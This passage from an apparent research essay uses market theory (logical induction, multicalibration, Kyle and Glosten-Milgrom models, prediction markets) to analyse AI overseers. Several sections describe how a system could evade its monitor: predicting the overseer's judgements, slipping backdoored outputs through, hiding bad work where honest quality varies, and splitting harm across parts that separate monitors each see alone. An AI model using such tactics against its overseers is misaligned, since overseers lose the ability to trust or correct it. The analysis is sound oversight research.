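His proof turns the order book into a computer. The number of unfilled sell orders for a security at a certain price serves as a counter. Each new sell order at that price adds one. A buy order subtracts one if any sell orders are left at that price, and otherwise it is filled at a slightly higher price. Brokers' software can make the next order depend on the price paid, so the system can act differently when a counter reaches zero. A machine with a few counters and this ability can run any program.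 So if the number of orders is unlimited, no algorithm can always tell whether a given order will be filled.

If the number and size of orders are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but Weinberger states as a theorem that the question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, and most experts think they are harder than NP-complete ones. Weinberger gives a detailed construction for the unlimited case, but only a few sentences of argument for the limited one.

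The theorem is about exact answers in the worst case, so it does not show that actual prices are hard to predict profitably. A trader can make money from predictions that are right 55% of the time. Weinberger himself expects the traders with the most computing power to keep an advantage. Similarly, an overseer that was safe only because its errors were too complicated to work out would presumably remain vulnerable to whoever had the most computing power.

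### Logical induction

A definition of efficiency relative to computing power is more useful if someone can build a predictor that meets it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this, because a predictor would have to know every logical truth to be safe from every Dutch book. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, a bookie who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who gives that claim a probability below 1.

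*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires safety only against bettors with limited computing time. On each day n, a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a logical language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's probability. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. For example, by day n it might have found every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

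A trader is a program that outputs a strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy states how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50, by buying below 0.50 and selling at 0.50 or above. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones makes no trade at some price in between.

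To decide whether a trader is beating the market, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world", a way of making sentences true or false that fits what the prover has shown so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover proves the sentence, the trader might lose everything it has paid. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

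A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares sell for $0.20 and $0.30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. Its prices can still contain arbitrages, as long as no such trader can make unlimited money from them at limited risk.

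### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It works in four steps.

1. **Resist one trader.** The market maker reads the trader's strategy for day n and looks for prices at which it cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Imagine raising the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell. Because the strategy is continuous, some set of prices leaves nothing to adjust. At those prices, the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, which can never make a profit. The market maker searches until it finds prices close enough to these. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.
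2. **Give traders budgets.** A second program scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any world that is still possible.
3. **Combine the traders.** A "trading firm" goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds trader k on day k. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, and multiplies that copy's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. **Set prices against the firm.** Each day the market maker treats the whole firm as a single trader.

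The firm gains less than $1 in total, and the weights are small enough that all its traders together can lose at most $2. If one trader's winnings grew without limit, the others could not lose enough to cancel them, and the firm would gain without limit too. So no trader exploits the market. The same bounds imply that trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars after it joins.

### What logical inductors learn

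Prices that meet the criterion reflect patterns before anyone can prove them, which is one of several properties an overseer would want. If a fast program produces a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to find. Otherwise a trader could buy a theorem whenever its price was too low, wait for the proof, and repeat. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. A logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to each new run giving one of these outputs, long before the run ends.

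If no efficient rule can pick out claims that are true more often than the rest, the price of each claim approaches the fraction of the claims that are true. So if remote digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. If a logical inductor prices infinitely many claims near 0.80, and the share of those claims that are true converges, that share converges to about 80%.

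The result closest to relative efficiency concerns bias. If an efficient rule gives each claim a weight between 0 and 1, possibly depending on the prices, and the weights add up to infinity, then the weighted average of price minus truth value keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. So if the average converges, it converges to zero. It does converge if an efficient program can find out how the earlier selected claims turned out before the inductor prices the next one.

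Without this feedback, good prices can have a very poor track record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims grouped into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π decides whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A price of 0.50 is right for each claim, but it looks badly biased after a billion true claims in a row.

### A logical inductor as an overseer

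In the limit, and with good feedback, this is close to what an overseer needs to meet all three requirements relative to a system with limited computing time. The weighting rules cover the outputs the system selects, and the traders cover its reasoning. But prices may take a very long time to get close to their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, the time its price takes to get close to 1. Such a function would let you determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

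The losses before then can be enormous. By the bound above, the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $10, might win up to 3 × 2³⁰ dollars, or about $3.2 billion. An overseer that was fooled a million times and never again would still meet the criterion, even if one of those million outputs contained a backdoor.

A logical inductor also needs more computing time than the traders it resists. The algorithm runs an ever-growing list of traders and then searches for prices by brute force. No algorithm could avoid needing this extra time completely, as the sentence about its own price shows. Suppose there is one such sentence for each day, true exactly when its price that day is below 0.50. A trader with time to compute the price in advance would know whether the sentence was true. It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell, gain at least 50 cents once the sentence was proved or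 disproved, and repeat. So a system that can compute its overseer's judgements in advance can always outguess it on some claims.

The market maker has another advantage over real overseers because it reads each trader's strategy before setting the prices. Developers do not know how a system would respond to every possible score. The system may also have seen things that no program on the list has seen. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

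### A finite list of tests

Multicalibration gives a guarantee that developers can use with finite data. It protects against a chosen list of efficient traders rather than all of them. Oversight methods such as prover-estimator debate have a similar aim.

Let p(x) be the overseer's probability that output x is good, and let y be 1 if it is good and 0 if not. A test c gives each output a number between −1 and 1, which you can think of as the size of a bet. The overseer passes if, for every test c in the class,

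|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ ε,

so that no bet on the list earns more than ε on average.

If the tests use only the output x, this condition is called multiaccuracy. If they use only the score p(x), it is a form of calibration, which *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) describes as the error being nearly uncorrelated with functions of the prediction. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows tests that use both x and p(x). An overseer needs such tests because a system can choose outputs by both their features and their scores.

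Suppose an overseer gives probability 0.6 to each of 400 answers. The answers are short or long, and some cite a source.

| Answers (100 of each) | Number correct | Average of y − p |
|---|---|---|
| Short, no source | 80 | +0.2 |
| Short, with source | 40 | −0.2 |
| Long, no source | 40 | −0.2 |
| Long, with source | 80 | +0.2 |

The overseer is calibrated, since 240 of the 400 answers are correct. It also passes the tests "long" and "cites a source", because the errors in each group cancel. As with the product of random returns, neither feature helps predict the errors without the other. But the test "long and cites a source" earns 0.2 on a quarter of the answers, or 0.05 on average. The overseer therefore fails if ε is 0.01 and this test is on the list.

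An auditor who finds this failure can raise the probability for those 100 answers to 0.8, which lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.23. The overseer then fails the test "long", which it passed before, because the errors on long answers no longer cancel. Here too, a partial correction lets a simpler opponent exploit the overseer. Three more corrections fix the other groups and lower the Brier score to 0.20.

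This procedure always ends. Whenever the overseer fails a test, shifting its probabilities in the direction of that test can lower the Brier score by at least ε². The score is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01, however many tests are in the class. Finding a failed test in a large class is difficult, and much harder than checking a candidate, as with Maymin's trading strategies.

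The guarantee is weak for rare outputs. If a test picks out a share s of the outputs, the average error on them can be as large as ε/s. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.02 if the test picks out half the outputs. If it picks out one in a hundred, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The averages also depend on the mix of outputs, and training on the overseer's scores changes that mix.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

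Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns the same idea into a guessing game. One set contains real records, each with an output, its score and whether the output was good. A second set replaces the real verdict with a coin flip that comes up "good" with probability equal to the score. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) defines the condition as met if no test in a chosen class can tell the two sets apart.

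In the example, the simulated records would show about 60 correct answers among the 100 long ones with a source, while the real records show 80. A test that looks at this group could tell the difference. In general, if a test A reads a whole record, the gap between its average results on real and simulated records is

E[(A(x, 1, p) − A(x, 0, p)) × (y − p(x))].

This is the earlier condition with c equal to the first bracket. Therefore, someone has a profitable bet if and only if they can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

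Perdomo and Recht's method passes such tests by offsetting past errors. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends it to outcomes more complicated than yes or no, and gives efficient algorithms for some classes with infinitely many tests. Methods of this type suit an overseer whose system picks outputs to cause trouble, because they make no assumptions about where the cases come from. But they need the true outcome after each forecast, which developers often cannot observe.

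*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves lower and upper bounds on how much data multicalibration needs. For the lower bound, it constructs a hard case in which a multicalibrated predictor would have to decode a hidden message exactly, which takes many examples.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* examines how much accuracy good decisions require. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves many users with different costs for different mistakes. Each user who acts on its predictions does about as well as with the best rule from some comparison class. Earlier work had shown that a predictor is an omnipredictor if it is both calibrated and multiaccurate. Such a predictor also passes a test stronger than omniprediction, which compares the users' losses on real and simulated outcomes. The 2026 paper proves that this test is equivalent in power to calibration and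 multiaccuracy together. Omniprediction alone is much weaker, and does not even require the average prediction to match the average outcome. So developers cannot conclude from an overseer's record of good decisions that a system is unable to predict the overseer's errors.

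## Trading against someone who knows more

An edge is exploitable only if the party that has it can gain by acting on it. A party that knows less might therefore stay safe without learning more, either by refusing to trade or by setting prices that allow for what the other side may know. Economists have worked out how much protection each defence gives.

### When nobody should trade

Suppose a grain trader learns privately, months before the harvest, how well the crop is doing. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, use this example to ask whether private information gives anyone a reason to trade. Their no-trade theorem has four premises:

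1. Before the information arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would benefit them. Nobody still needs to insure against a bad harvest or raise cash.
2. Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
3. The traders agree on how to interpret evidence. They may disagree about how likely a bad harvest is, but they agree on how likely each possible report would be if the harvest were bad.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

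Under these premises, none of the traders expects to gain from a trade that they all accept. If they all dislike risk, they do not trade.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after the reports arrive, the traders find a trade that all of them accept and at least one strictly prefers to doing nothing. Before the reports arrived, they could have signed a contract to make this trade exactly when its acceptance would be common knowledge. That contract would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, but by the first premise no such contract remained. However, the first premise covers only contracts on the harvest itself, and this contract also depends on the reports. The third premise closes this gap, because traders who interpret evidence alike and dislike risk would be at least as happy with a contract that paid the average amount for each harvest, regardless of the reports.

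The theorem holds because an offer to trade reveals something about what the other party knows. In Milgrom and Stokey's worked example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider a one-dollar bet that Ann wins if some event happens and Ben wins if it doesn't. One of five clues occurs, but Ann and Ben each learn only roughly which one.

| Clue | Probability of this clue and the event | Probability of this clue and no event | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
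|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose clue 3 occurs. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3. Given only their own information, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so both accept. Thinking one step further does not change Ann's mind. Ben's information would favour the bet whether the clue was 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

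A fully rational Ann starts from the cases where someone would obviously refuse. She would refuse after clue 5, because the event is then only 20% likely. Ben can work this out, so if he knows that the clue is 4 or 5 and Ann accepts, he can infer that it is 4, which gives him only a one-in-four chance of winning. He should therefore refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5". Ann, who knows that the clue is 3 or 4, can then see that Ben will accept only if it is 3, when the bet is even. The slightest dislike of risk is enough to make her decline.

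The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would accept him as a member.

An overseer can't fully use this defence, because it usually has to score whatever the system submits. But it can still treat the system's choices as evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that either acts on its own or asks a human, who either trusts it or takes a penalty to check. The AI's decision to ask is public, and both players update on it using Bayes' rule.

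The theorem also assumes that traders draw every conclusion their information supports. Li and Deng (2025) ask in *Will AI Trade?* what happens when computing power is limited, but they use "trade" to mean a failure to reach an equilibrium. We therefore cannot infer from their result whether a fast reasoner could exploit a slow one.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Milgrom and Stokey also proved that prices can come to reflect private information without anyone trading. In one equilibrium, the change in prices reveals everything the traders collectively know. Even in less revealing equilibria, once traders have seen the change in prices, their own information adds nothing to their estimates. Milgrom and Stokey concluded that private information is worthless to the person who has it.

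But if information is worthless, nobody will pay to gather it, and then prices can't reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz had already described this problem as a paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reveal everything the informed traders know, each of them could stop paying for information, infer it from the price for free, and do just as well, so they all stop. But once nobody is informed, the first trader to pay for information can make a profit, so the market has no equilibrium in either case.

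Grossman and Stiglitz avoid the paradox by adding noise. In their model, an asset returns θ + ε. Traders can pay c to observe θ, but nobody can observe ε. The supply of the asset also varies randomly. When uninformed traders see a high price, they cannot tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is scarce, so the price only partly reveals θ. Traders buy information until the advantage of having it just covers its cost, a result Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

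As long as some traders are informed and others are not, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If the two variances are equal and ac is 0.05, the price misses about 10% of the variation in θ. Cheaper information makes the price more revealing, and so does better information.

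The formula does not include the amount of noise. A noisier supply makes the price less revealing, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it and their trades make the price more revealing. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the price stays just as revealing, but the share of informed traders and the amount of trading both shrink towards zero. Grossman and Stiglitz also expect markets with very revealing prices to be thin, because people with nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

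They wrote only about markets, but the paradox seems to apply to any developer who pays auditors for each error they find in an overseer. As errors became rarer, searching would eventually cost the auditors more than it earned them, and they would stop before finding them all.

### A market maker that breaks even

Both models suggest someone must trade for reasons other than information. Economists call such people liquidity traders if they need to raise or invest cash, and noise traders if their motives are left unexplained. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes noise traders as a theoretical hypothesis. Traders of either kind give a less-informed party a second defence, which is to trade with everyone at prices that make up for its losses to people who know more.

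Market makers, who quote prices at which they will buy from and sell to anyone, depend on this defence. They face adverse selection: the people most eager to accept a price are those who know it is wrong. A passage quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes the essence of the business as gaining more from liquidity traders than one loses to informed traders.

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) works out which prices achieve this. Suppose a stock is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. One trader in five is an insider who knows which. The rest don't know, and are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the price. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy or sell one share. The market maker cannot tell which traders are insiders, and competition forces its expected profit on each trade to zero.

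Let A be the price at which it sells. The next trader is an insider who wants to buy with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the market maker then loses 100 − A. The next trader is an uninformed buyer with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the market maker then gains A − 50 on average. It breaks even when

0.1 × (100 − A) = 0.4 × (A − 50),

which gives A = 60. By the same reasoning, it buys at 40. An insider gains 40 on every trade, while an uninformed trader loses 10 on average.

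| Out of 100 traders | Number | Average gain each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Uninformed traders | 80 | −10 | −800 |
| Market maker | | | 0 |

The gap between the two prices exists even though the market maker has no costs and makes no profit. The gap is proportional to the share of insiders, so if one trader in ten were an insider, the prices would be 55 and 45.

The price of 60 is also the market maker's estimate of the stock's value after someone buys it. A purchase is 60% likely if the stock is worth 100 and 40% likely if it is worth 0, so a purchase raises the probability that it is worth 100 from 50% to 60%. The market maker therefore never regrets a trade when it happens, because the price already accounts for a purchase being more likely when the stock is worth 100.

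Each purchase multiplies the odds that the stock is worth 100 by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. After one purchase, the market maker's new prices are about 69 for buyers and 50 for sellers. The market maker needs an average of 60 trades to become 99% sure of the true value, or 230 if one trader in ten is an insider. A larger share of insiders makes trading more expensive at first, but prices also approach the true value faster.

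Glosten and Milgrom prove that transaction prices form a martingale relative to everything the public and the market maker know, so the market is efficient in Fama's semi-strong form. Yet an insider who buys at 60 knows that the price is 40 too low.

One can infer from the model that an overseer may break even and still not be efficient relative to someone who knows more. Suppose the overseer acts as a buyer and gives each output a reward of 40. The outputs it receives are worth 40 on average, so its scores are calibrated. But the informed sellers submit outputs they know to be worthless, and the uninformed ones submit outputs worth 50. The overseer has met the first requirement at best, and it avoids an overall loss only because its general suspicion lowers the reward for honest outputs below their worth.

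*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) directly compares markets with oversight. Someone who buys information and someone who rates the answers of a more capable AI both have to judge something the other side understands better, often with no correct answer to check against. The paper analyses both problems in a single Bayesian framework and looks at markets where language models make the purchasing decisions.

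### When suspicion closes the market

Uninformed traders in the example keep trading however bad the prices are. Glosten and Milgrom also consider traders who walk away. Suppose the most that an uninformed trader would pay for the stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the same figure is the least that trader would accept for it. A higher selling price now drives away some of the buyers who cover the market maker's losses, so it has to raise the price further. If a share α of traders are insiders, the break-even selling price becomes

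50 + 50 × α / (1 − α).

| Share of insiders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 33% | 25 | 75 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |

When half the traders are insiders, nobody can gain by trading at the break-even prices, so the market closes. Glosten and Milgrom equate this with George Akerlof's lemons problem, in which buyers who cannot judge quality offer so little that sellers withdraw all their good products.

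A closed market tends to stay closed. Trades bring the insiders' information into the price, so without them the market maker learns nothing and has no reason to offer better prices. The market reopens only if the insiders leave or their information gets out in some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others, because it would learn from the early trades. Competition prevents this, since a rival would undercut the market maker on the profitable trades.

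In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed. They lost most when prices had drifted far from the asset's true value. A small group of informed traders could then set off a sudden reversal, and market makers with large holdings could not sell them in time. Better-informed markets were more predictable, and market makers held less stock in them. Informed opponents can therefore benefit a party that learns from them, even though it loses to them on individual trades.

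An overseer that accepted nothing might likewise protect itself from bad outputs but would get no evidence of where its judgements were wrong. Unlike a market maker facing competitors, a developer could choose to take some early losses to learn.

### How an insider uses noise

Glosten and Milgrom's insiders can trade only one share at a time, so they have no reason to limit their trading. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets a single insider choose how much to trade.

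An asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. Noise traders place a random net order u, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The insider knows v but not u, and places an order for x shares. Market makers see only the total, x + u, set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total, and then supply the shares.

Each side's best rule depends on the other's. Suppose the market makers use a linear rule,

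price = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ is the amount by which one more share raises the price. The insider then expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx) × x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). In other words, the insider buys until the expected price has moved halfway to the true value. Beyond that point, the extra cost of all the shares outweighs the profit on another one.

Now take the market makers' side. If the insider's order is proportional to v − p₀, a regression of the value on the total order gives the best estimate, which is linear. The two rules are consistent with each other only when

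λ = σ_v / (2σ_u).

The insider's expected profit, averaged over all possible values, is then ½ × σ_v × σ_u. Seeing the total order halves the market makers' variance about v, so the price reflects half of the insider's information.

Suppose p₀ is 100, σ_v is 10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is 0.005, so the price rises by 1 for every 200 shares of net buying. An insider who knows the asset is worth 110 buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of 105 and makes 5,000 on average. An order for 2,000 shares would raise the expected price to 110 and leave no profit. The market makers break even, and the noise traders lose 5,000 on average.

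If the noise doubles, the same insider buys 2,000 shares, still at an expected price of 105, and makes 10,000. Kyle calls the noise camouflage because it hides the insider's trades. The price is exactly as informative as before because the insider trades more heavily. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the price also stays as informative, but because more traders become informed. The insider's profit therefore depends on how well the information can be hidden as well as on how many bits it contains. Kyle assumes that the insider is indifferent to risk and has ample money, and notes that the result about noise would disappear if the insider were averse to risk.

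Over repeated rounds of trading, the insider reveals the information gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, the final price reflects all of it and is therefore correct. The insider has still profited from earlier errors in the price, which an auditor who compared only the final price with the true value would miss.

Kyle does not discuss oversight, but if these results carry over to it, a system that wanted to pass off bad work would do best on tasks where honest work varies most in quality. A poor output would stand out less there and give the overseer less reason to lower its estimate of the system's other work.

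### Adding an investigator

Kyle's market makers can only adjust the price, while regulators can look at individual accounts and punish insiders, so the regulators' position is closer to that of a developer who audits a system's outputs.

*Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) adds a regulator to Kyle's single-period model. The chance of a successful prosecution rises with the size of the insider's order but never reaches certainty. Without this risk, the insider would place an order on the same scale as the noise traders' combined net order. The risk leads the insider to choose a size between that and an ordinary trader's order. For example, if 10,000 people place independent orders, their net order is typically about 100 times the size of a single one, because most purchases and sales cancel. The insider's order would then be between 1 and 100 times the ordinary size.

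A large crowd therefore protects the insider by hiding the order from the market makers and giving investigators more accounts to check. When Ma and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1980 to 2018, they found that enforcement deterred insiders but prices became less informative. The insiders' trades harmed the people they traded with, but were also one of the ways information reached prices.

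*Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models an investigation that runs throughout the trading period. Once the regulator catches the insider, the insider stops trading and the asset's value becomes public. Qiao and Xia find that higher penalties do not make up for less diligent monitoring, because an insider who expects to escape detection gives little weight to the punishment. Trading may also intensify without limit near the end of the period, when the regulator has little time left to act.

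A penalty's effect also depends on what it is based on. In the model, civil penalties are based on the insider's profit, and criminal penalties mainly on the trading strategy. Civil penalties alone allow infinitely many equilibria, which differ in when the insider trades. Criminal penalties allow only one, so they restrict the timing of trades as well as their size.

Another approach is to make insiders disclose their trades afterwards. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, find that prices then reflect inside information sooner and insiders earn less than in Kyle's model. But an insider who knows that others will study today's trade has a reason to disguise it, giving up some profit now to protect later profits. Auditing a monitored system's outputs after the fact might similarly reveal some of what the system knew, but also reward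 it for making its choices harder to interpret.

Real informed traders do seem to trade when they are harder to detect. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) studied activist investors, who buy large stakes in companies to change how they are run. US law requires these investors to report their recent trades once their stake passes 5%, so researchers can later identify the days when an informed buyer was trading. The activists' purchases pushed prices up, but the standard measures of adverse selection, which should rise when informed traders are active, were lower on those days than on others.

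Collin-Dufresne and Fos give two reasons. The activists bought when trading was already heavy, and they used limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price that someone else must accept. A market maker who relied on the standard measures would have felt safest on the days when it was most likely to be trading with someone who knew more.

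## Prediction markets: how well prices collect what traders know

Market makers lose money to informed traders, but the organisers of a prediction market want informed traders to take part because their trades move prices closer to the truth. Suppose a contract pays 1 if an output is good and nothing otherwise. An overseer could use its price to estimate the probability that the output is good, provided the price reflects enough of what the traders know.

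### When a price is a probability

A market price can differ from the probability of the event, although news reports often present a price of 0.62 as a 62% chance. Traders' attitudes to risk can cause the difference, as with the stock whose price implies a one-in-three chance when the actual chance is even. Disagreement among traders can also cause it, even if none of them minds risk.

The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a simple model. Traders have equal budgets, and each spends their whole budget on the side they think is better value. At a price of p, a budget of 1 buys 1/p contracts on the event ("yes") or 1/(1 − p) contracts against it ("no"). Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, so the market balances when a share p of the traders buy "yes". An observer can therefore infer from the price only that a share p of the traders think the event is more likely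 than p.

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the range of possible average beliefs at a price of p as p² to 2p − p². At a price of 0.7, for example, 70% of the traders have beliefs above 0.7 and 30% have beliefs below it. If the optimists are barely above 0.7 and the pessimists think the event is impossible, the average belief is 0.49. If the optimists are certain the event will happen and the pessimists are barely below 0.7, the average is 0.91.

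Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz gave a more favourable answer in the same year. Suppose traders maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, like Kelly's gambler, instead of staking everything. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys

w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. Purchases and sales cancel when p is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If two equally rich traders believe 0.9 and 0.5, the price is 0.7. If the first is three times as rich as the second, it is 0.8. Bürgi and colleagues note that no other member of a standard family of attitudes to risk gives this result. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices usually remain useful estimates of the average belief, though sometimes biased ones.

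Even an exact average of beliefs can waste information. Suppose two traders each give an event a probability of 0.5, then independently find evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each now gives the event a probability of 0.8, so the average is 0.8. Their combined evidence favours the event by 16 to 1, which implies a probability of 0.94. To reach 0.94, the traders have to learn from each other's trades.

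### Paying traders for what they know

The no-trade theorem implies that rational people have no reason to bet against each other on private information alone, so a market on an obscure question may attract no traders. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a sponsor funds an automated market maker that always offers a price.

Hanson's method builds on the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a single forecaster's payment rises with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters who cannot affect the outcome expect the highest payment if they report what they believe. Hanson applies this rule to a series of people who revise one shared forecast. Someone who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to r receives b × (ln r − ln p), where b is set by the sponsor. This amount is negative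 if they lowered the probability.

If a trader believes the probabilities are q₁, …, qₙ and the current prices are p₁, …, pₙ, the best move is to change the prices to q. The trader then expects

b × Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is b times the relative entropy between the trader's belief and the price.

Traders do not need to think about logarithms, because the market maker can sell ordinary contracts that give the same payments. Let xᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that it has sold so far. It calculates the cost function

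C(x) = b × ln(Σ e^(xᵢ/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of one more contract on outcome i is then e^(xᵢ/b) divided by the sum of these terms over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose b is 100, an event's price is 0.5, and a trader correctly believes its probability is 0.8. To move the price to 0.8, the trader must buy about 139 contracts, which cost about 92 in total. The trader gains 47 if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of about 19.

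The sponsor's loss has a fixed limit, however many people trade. The sponsor pays each trader for the change from the price the previous trader left, so the intermediate prices cancel when we add up the payments, and the total depends only on the first and last prices. In the worst case, the price of the true outcome goes from 1/n to 1, and the sponsor loses b ln n. With two outcomes and b = 100, that is about 69.

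The sponsor pays this subsidy to learn what the traders know. If the market price starts at the right probability given public information and ends at the right probability given everything the traders know, the sponsor pays on average b times the information gained, measured in nats. At b = 100, one bit (0.69 nats) costs about 69.

A subsidy can also avoid Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox, in which nobody gathers information because prices reveal it to everyone. If the trader above had to spend 30 to learn that the probability was 0.8, an expected profit of 19 would not be enough. The sponsor would have to raise b to at least 156, which would raise its maximum loss to at least 108. Paying traders to correct small errors is much harder. When b is 100, moving the price from 0.78 to a correct 0.80 earns an average of only 0.12, so any trading cost above that would leave the error in place.

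### When prices combine everyone's information

Strategic traders may bluff or hide what they know, as Kyle's insider hides among noise traders. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that the price still eventually combines their information if the contract is "separable".

A contract is not separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader expects the same payout v no matter what each has seen, even though their combined information could show that the payout is not v. If a contract is separable and the traders' combined information determines its payout, the price converges to that payout in every equilibrium of repeated trading with a market maker like Hanson's. If the contract is not separable, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to the payout.

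In the standard counterexample, two traders each privately see one random bit, and a contract pays 1 if the bits differ. Each trader thinks the contract is worth 0.5, whichever bit they hold. The price starts at 0.5 and nobody trades, though their two bits together determine the payoff. By contrast, a contract that pays 1 only if both bits are 1 is separable. Its price starts at 0.25, and a trader who holds a 0 knows the contract is worthless and sells. A trader who holds a 1 buys until the price is 0.5. The other trader can then infer that bit and moves the price to the correct value.

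The failure can disappear if the second trader's bit is biased. If that bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the first trader's estimate is 0.6 or 0.4, depending on their own bit, so they trade and reveal their bit. But the incentive to trade shrinks with the bias. If the probability is 0.51, the first trader expects to earn only 0.02 when b is 100.

Ostrovsky's counterexample about traders seems to apply also to an overseer that combines reports from several monitors. If two parts of an output are harmful only in combination, and each of two monitors sees only one part, both may honestly report nothing unusual.

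In *Informational Substitutes* (2016), Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner call traders' signals substitutes if each becomes less valuable once the others are public, and complements if each becomes more valuable. They prove that traders with substitutes reveal everything they know at the first opportunity, while traders with complements wait as long as they can. The table shows why, using average profits from Hanson's market maker with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5.

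| What the two traders know | Profit from revealing first | Profit from revealing second |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of the same event, each right 80% of the time | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| One random bit each, for a contract that pays if the bits differ | 0 | 69.3 |

In the second case, whoever trades first lets the other trader collect the whole subsidy. Someone who checked the price before the deadline would see 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that nobody knew anything.

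### How accurate the prices are

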